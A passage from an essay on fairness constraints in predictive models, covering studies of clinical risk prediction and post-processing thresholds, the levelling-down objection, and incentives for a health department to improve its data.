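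Medical models have shown broader losses. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, trained models to predict deaths in hospital, long stays and readmissions. Their data came from Stanford's hospitals, a large insurance database and an intensive care unit in Boston. They added a penalty to the usual training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × difference between groups

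The difference could be measured across all patients' scores, as in statistical parity, or only across the scores of patients with the same outcome, as in equal error rates. A larger λ puts more weight on reducing the difference. The researchers tried six penalties at ten strengths on 25 combinations of database, outcome and grouping by race, sex or age.

The penalties usually narrowed the gaps they targeted, but they almost always made predictions worse within groups. In one model of readmission within 30 days, the strongest penalty reduced a measure of the difference in scores between age groups from 0.041 to 0.001. It also made the model much worse at identifying who would be readmitted in every age group, and scores that carry little information are easy to make similar. Sometimes a penalty failed to narrow the gap. In another readmission model, a penalty meant to equalise scores between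 men and women who were readmitted increased the difference from 0.0056 to 0.0069.

The unpenalised readmission model seems to have room for improvement. Pfohl and colleagues found that it scored a random readmitted patient above a random patient who was not readmitted 78% of the time among Asian patients, but only 66% of the time among Black patients. Its scores were still close to calibrated for both groups. Developers therefore have a reason to look for what the records of Black patients lack, but not to make predictions worse for Asian patients.

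More recent evidence on post-processing is mixed. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied a widely used tool to eight prediction tasks, including income, exam results, loan defaults and use of health care. The tool picks thresholds for each group, with some randomisation, to meet a chosen criterion. When Narla required equal error rates, the largest gap between groups narrowed in 15 of 21 combinations of task and model.

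Statistical parity was easier to improve where the gap in shares flagged was large to begin with. The gap narrowed in 9 of the 14 cases where it had exceeded 20 points, but widened in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 5. Some of the failures came from tiny groups, such as the seven Asian defendants and one Native American in the COMPAS test data. With groups of fewer than 30 people left out, the gap narrowed in 13 of the 14 cases. The last failure disappeared when Narla chose the thresholds on data the model had not been trained on.

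The loss of accuracy varied widely even for the same task. Three models of who would pass the bar exam all reduced the gap in selection rates by 96% or 97%, but one lost 15.9 percentage points of accuracy, another 14.8 and the third only 1.0. When the third model was required to equalise error rates instead, its gap in errors narrowed by only about 10%. On the health survey data, accuracy fell by between 7.1 and 13.3 points.

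These figures probably overstate the loss caused by equalising errors. Narla's original models used a standard threshold, while the adjusted ones were tuned for balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accuracy on cases and on non-cases. Some of the loss comes from this change, and the study gives no way to tell how much.

One lending result shows why an auditor should check the rates themselves as well as the ratio between them. The original model flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter as likely to default 2.8 times as often as those in the highest quarter. After the adjustment the ratio was 0.97, close to parity. But the share of borrowers flagged had risen from under 4% overall to about 40% in every income quarter, although only 20% defaulted. If the lender refused everyone the model flagged, poor borrowers would be ten times as likely to be refused a loan as before, and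 richer borrowers would also be refused far more often.

### When equality helps nobody

Philosophers call this kind of result levelling down. The usual objection is that equality cannot be worth much if it comes only from making some people worse off. The department's rule for equal false negative rates is almost entirely levelling down. It misses 120 more cases in group A and finds no additional cases in group B, and its only benefit is that 80 healthy people avoid an unnecessary phone call.

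Equalising error rates can take something from the better-served group without levelling down. When the department had only 500 calls, it could equalise false negative rates by moving 42 calls from group A to people in group B with the same risk, and it still found 300 cases. Whether that is fair is open to argument, but the objection to levelling down does not apply, because group B gained from group A's loss.

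Forecasts are different because giving one county a good forecast does not prevent another from having one. Making the first county's forecast worse could help the second only indirectly, for example if both were competing for the same ventilators and the first was winning because it could plan better. Even then, the state could divide the ventilators differently and keep both forecasts as accurate as possible.

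A supporter of equality might answer that unequal treatment is insulting, and that ending it has value even if nobody gets better care. This argument has some force when an institution has chosen to serve one group badly. People would reasonably object to a good clinic for one race and a bad one for another, and closing the good one might be better than keeping both. But the outreach model treats people with the same score the same way, and a forecaster who misses more cases in a county with an unpredictable outbreak has not insulted anyone there.

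### The incentive to find better data

Hardt and colleagues give the more practical reply that levelling down need not last, because the loss it causes gives an organisation a reason to predict better. We can calculate how strong that reason is using the short questionnaire that identifies another 100 people in group B with a 60% risk.

| Rule | Net benefit now | With the questionnaire | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
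| One threshold | 320 | 360 | 40 |
| Equal false negative rates | 240 | 360 | 120 |
| Equal error rates | 200 | 260 | 60 |

The questionnaire is worth three times as much to the department when false negative rates must be equal. Once the department has the questionnaire, it can meet this requirement at no loss, because one threshold gives both groups a false negative rate of 10%.

Requiring both error rates to be equal gives only half as much incentive here as the looser rule. Hardt and colleagues expect the stricter rule to give the stronger incentive, and for a small group it may. With the questionnaire, the false positive rate would be 15% in group B and 40% in group A. To equalise these rates, the department would have to raise 200 more false alarms in group B without finding any more cases, so it would be penalised for having learned to predict better for group B than for group A.

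The incentive also takes time to produce a net gain. Suppose the department runs one round of calls a year and needs two years to develop the questionnaire. Under equal false negative rates, it loses 80 in net benefit each year, or 160 by the time the questionnaire is ready. Even if the department would never have developed the questionnaire otherwise, the extra 40 a year it brings takes four more years to make up the loss. If no questionnaire can work, the loss is permanent. It falls mostly on patients in group A, who have no control over the department's research budget.

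The last point is the main weakness of the incentive argument in public health. A lender that approves bad loans loses its own money, but a university team loses little by publishing worse forecasts, and hospitals and their patients bear the consequences. In such cases it seems better to require the developer to report the gap, investigate it and adopt any affordable improvement, without making the forecasts worse in the meantime.

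Alternatively, the department could keep the false negative rate at or below 30% in each group. Compared with using a single threshold, it would make the same calls in group A and call 200 more people in group B, all of whom score 0.1. The resulting 1,000 calls would find 500 cases and cause 500 false alarms, for a net benefit of 250. This approach misses fewer cases in each group than equal error rates would, and its net benefit is higher. The net benefit is still 70 lower than with a single threshold, but the department finds 20 more cases in group B.

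### Narrowing the gap without loss

Some improvements have needed no such sacrifice. Obermeyer and colleagues made one by switching from predicting cost to predicting illness. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's combined forecasts also seem to have narrowed the gap between Hispanic and white counties. The case corrections that Smolyak and colleagues tested had more mixed effects.

How an adjustment is carried out can matter as much as the data. In Narla's health survey task, one model's gap in selection rates rose from 9 points to 25 after the adjustment. The tool had set its thresholds on records that the model had almost memorised, so the thresholds did not suit new patients. Setting them on separate records reduced the gap to about 4 points. But for two other types of model, using separate records gave smaller improvements than the original procedure, so developers need to test both.

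Better information can also widen the gap in error rates without harming anyone. Suppose the questionnaire worked only in group A, where it picked out 50 of the 400 low scorers, and 30 of those 50 were going to fall ill. Group A's false negative rate would fall from 10% to 2.5%, while group B's would stay at 40%. Under a strict requirement of equal error rates, this would be a step backwards, even though 30 more people would get treatment early and nobody in group B would lose a call.
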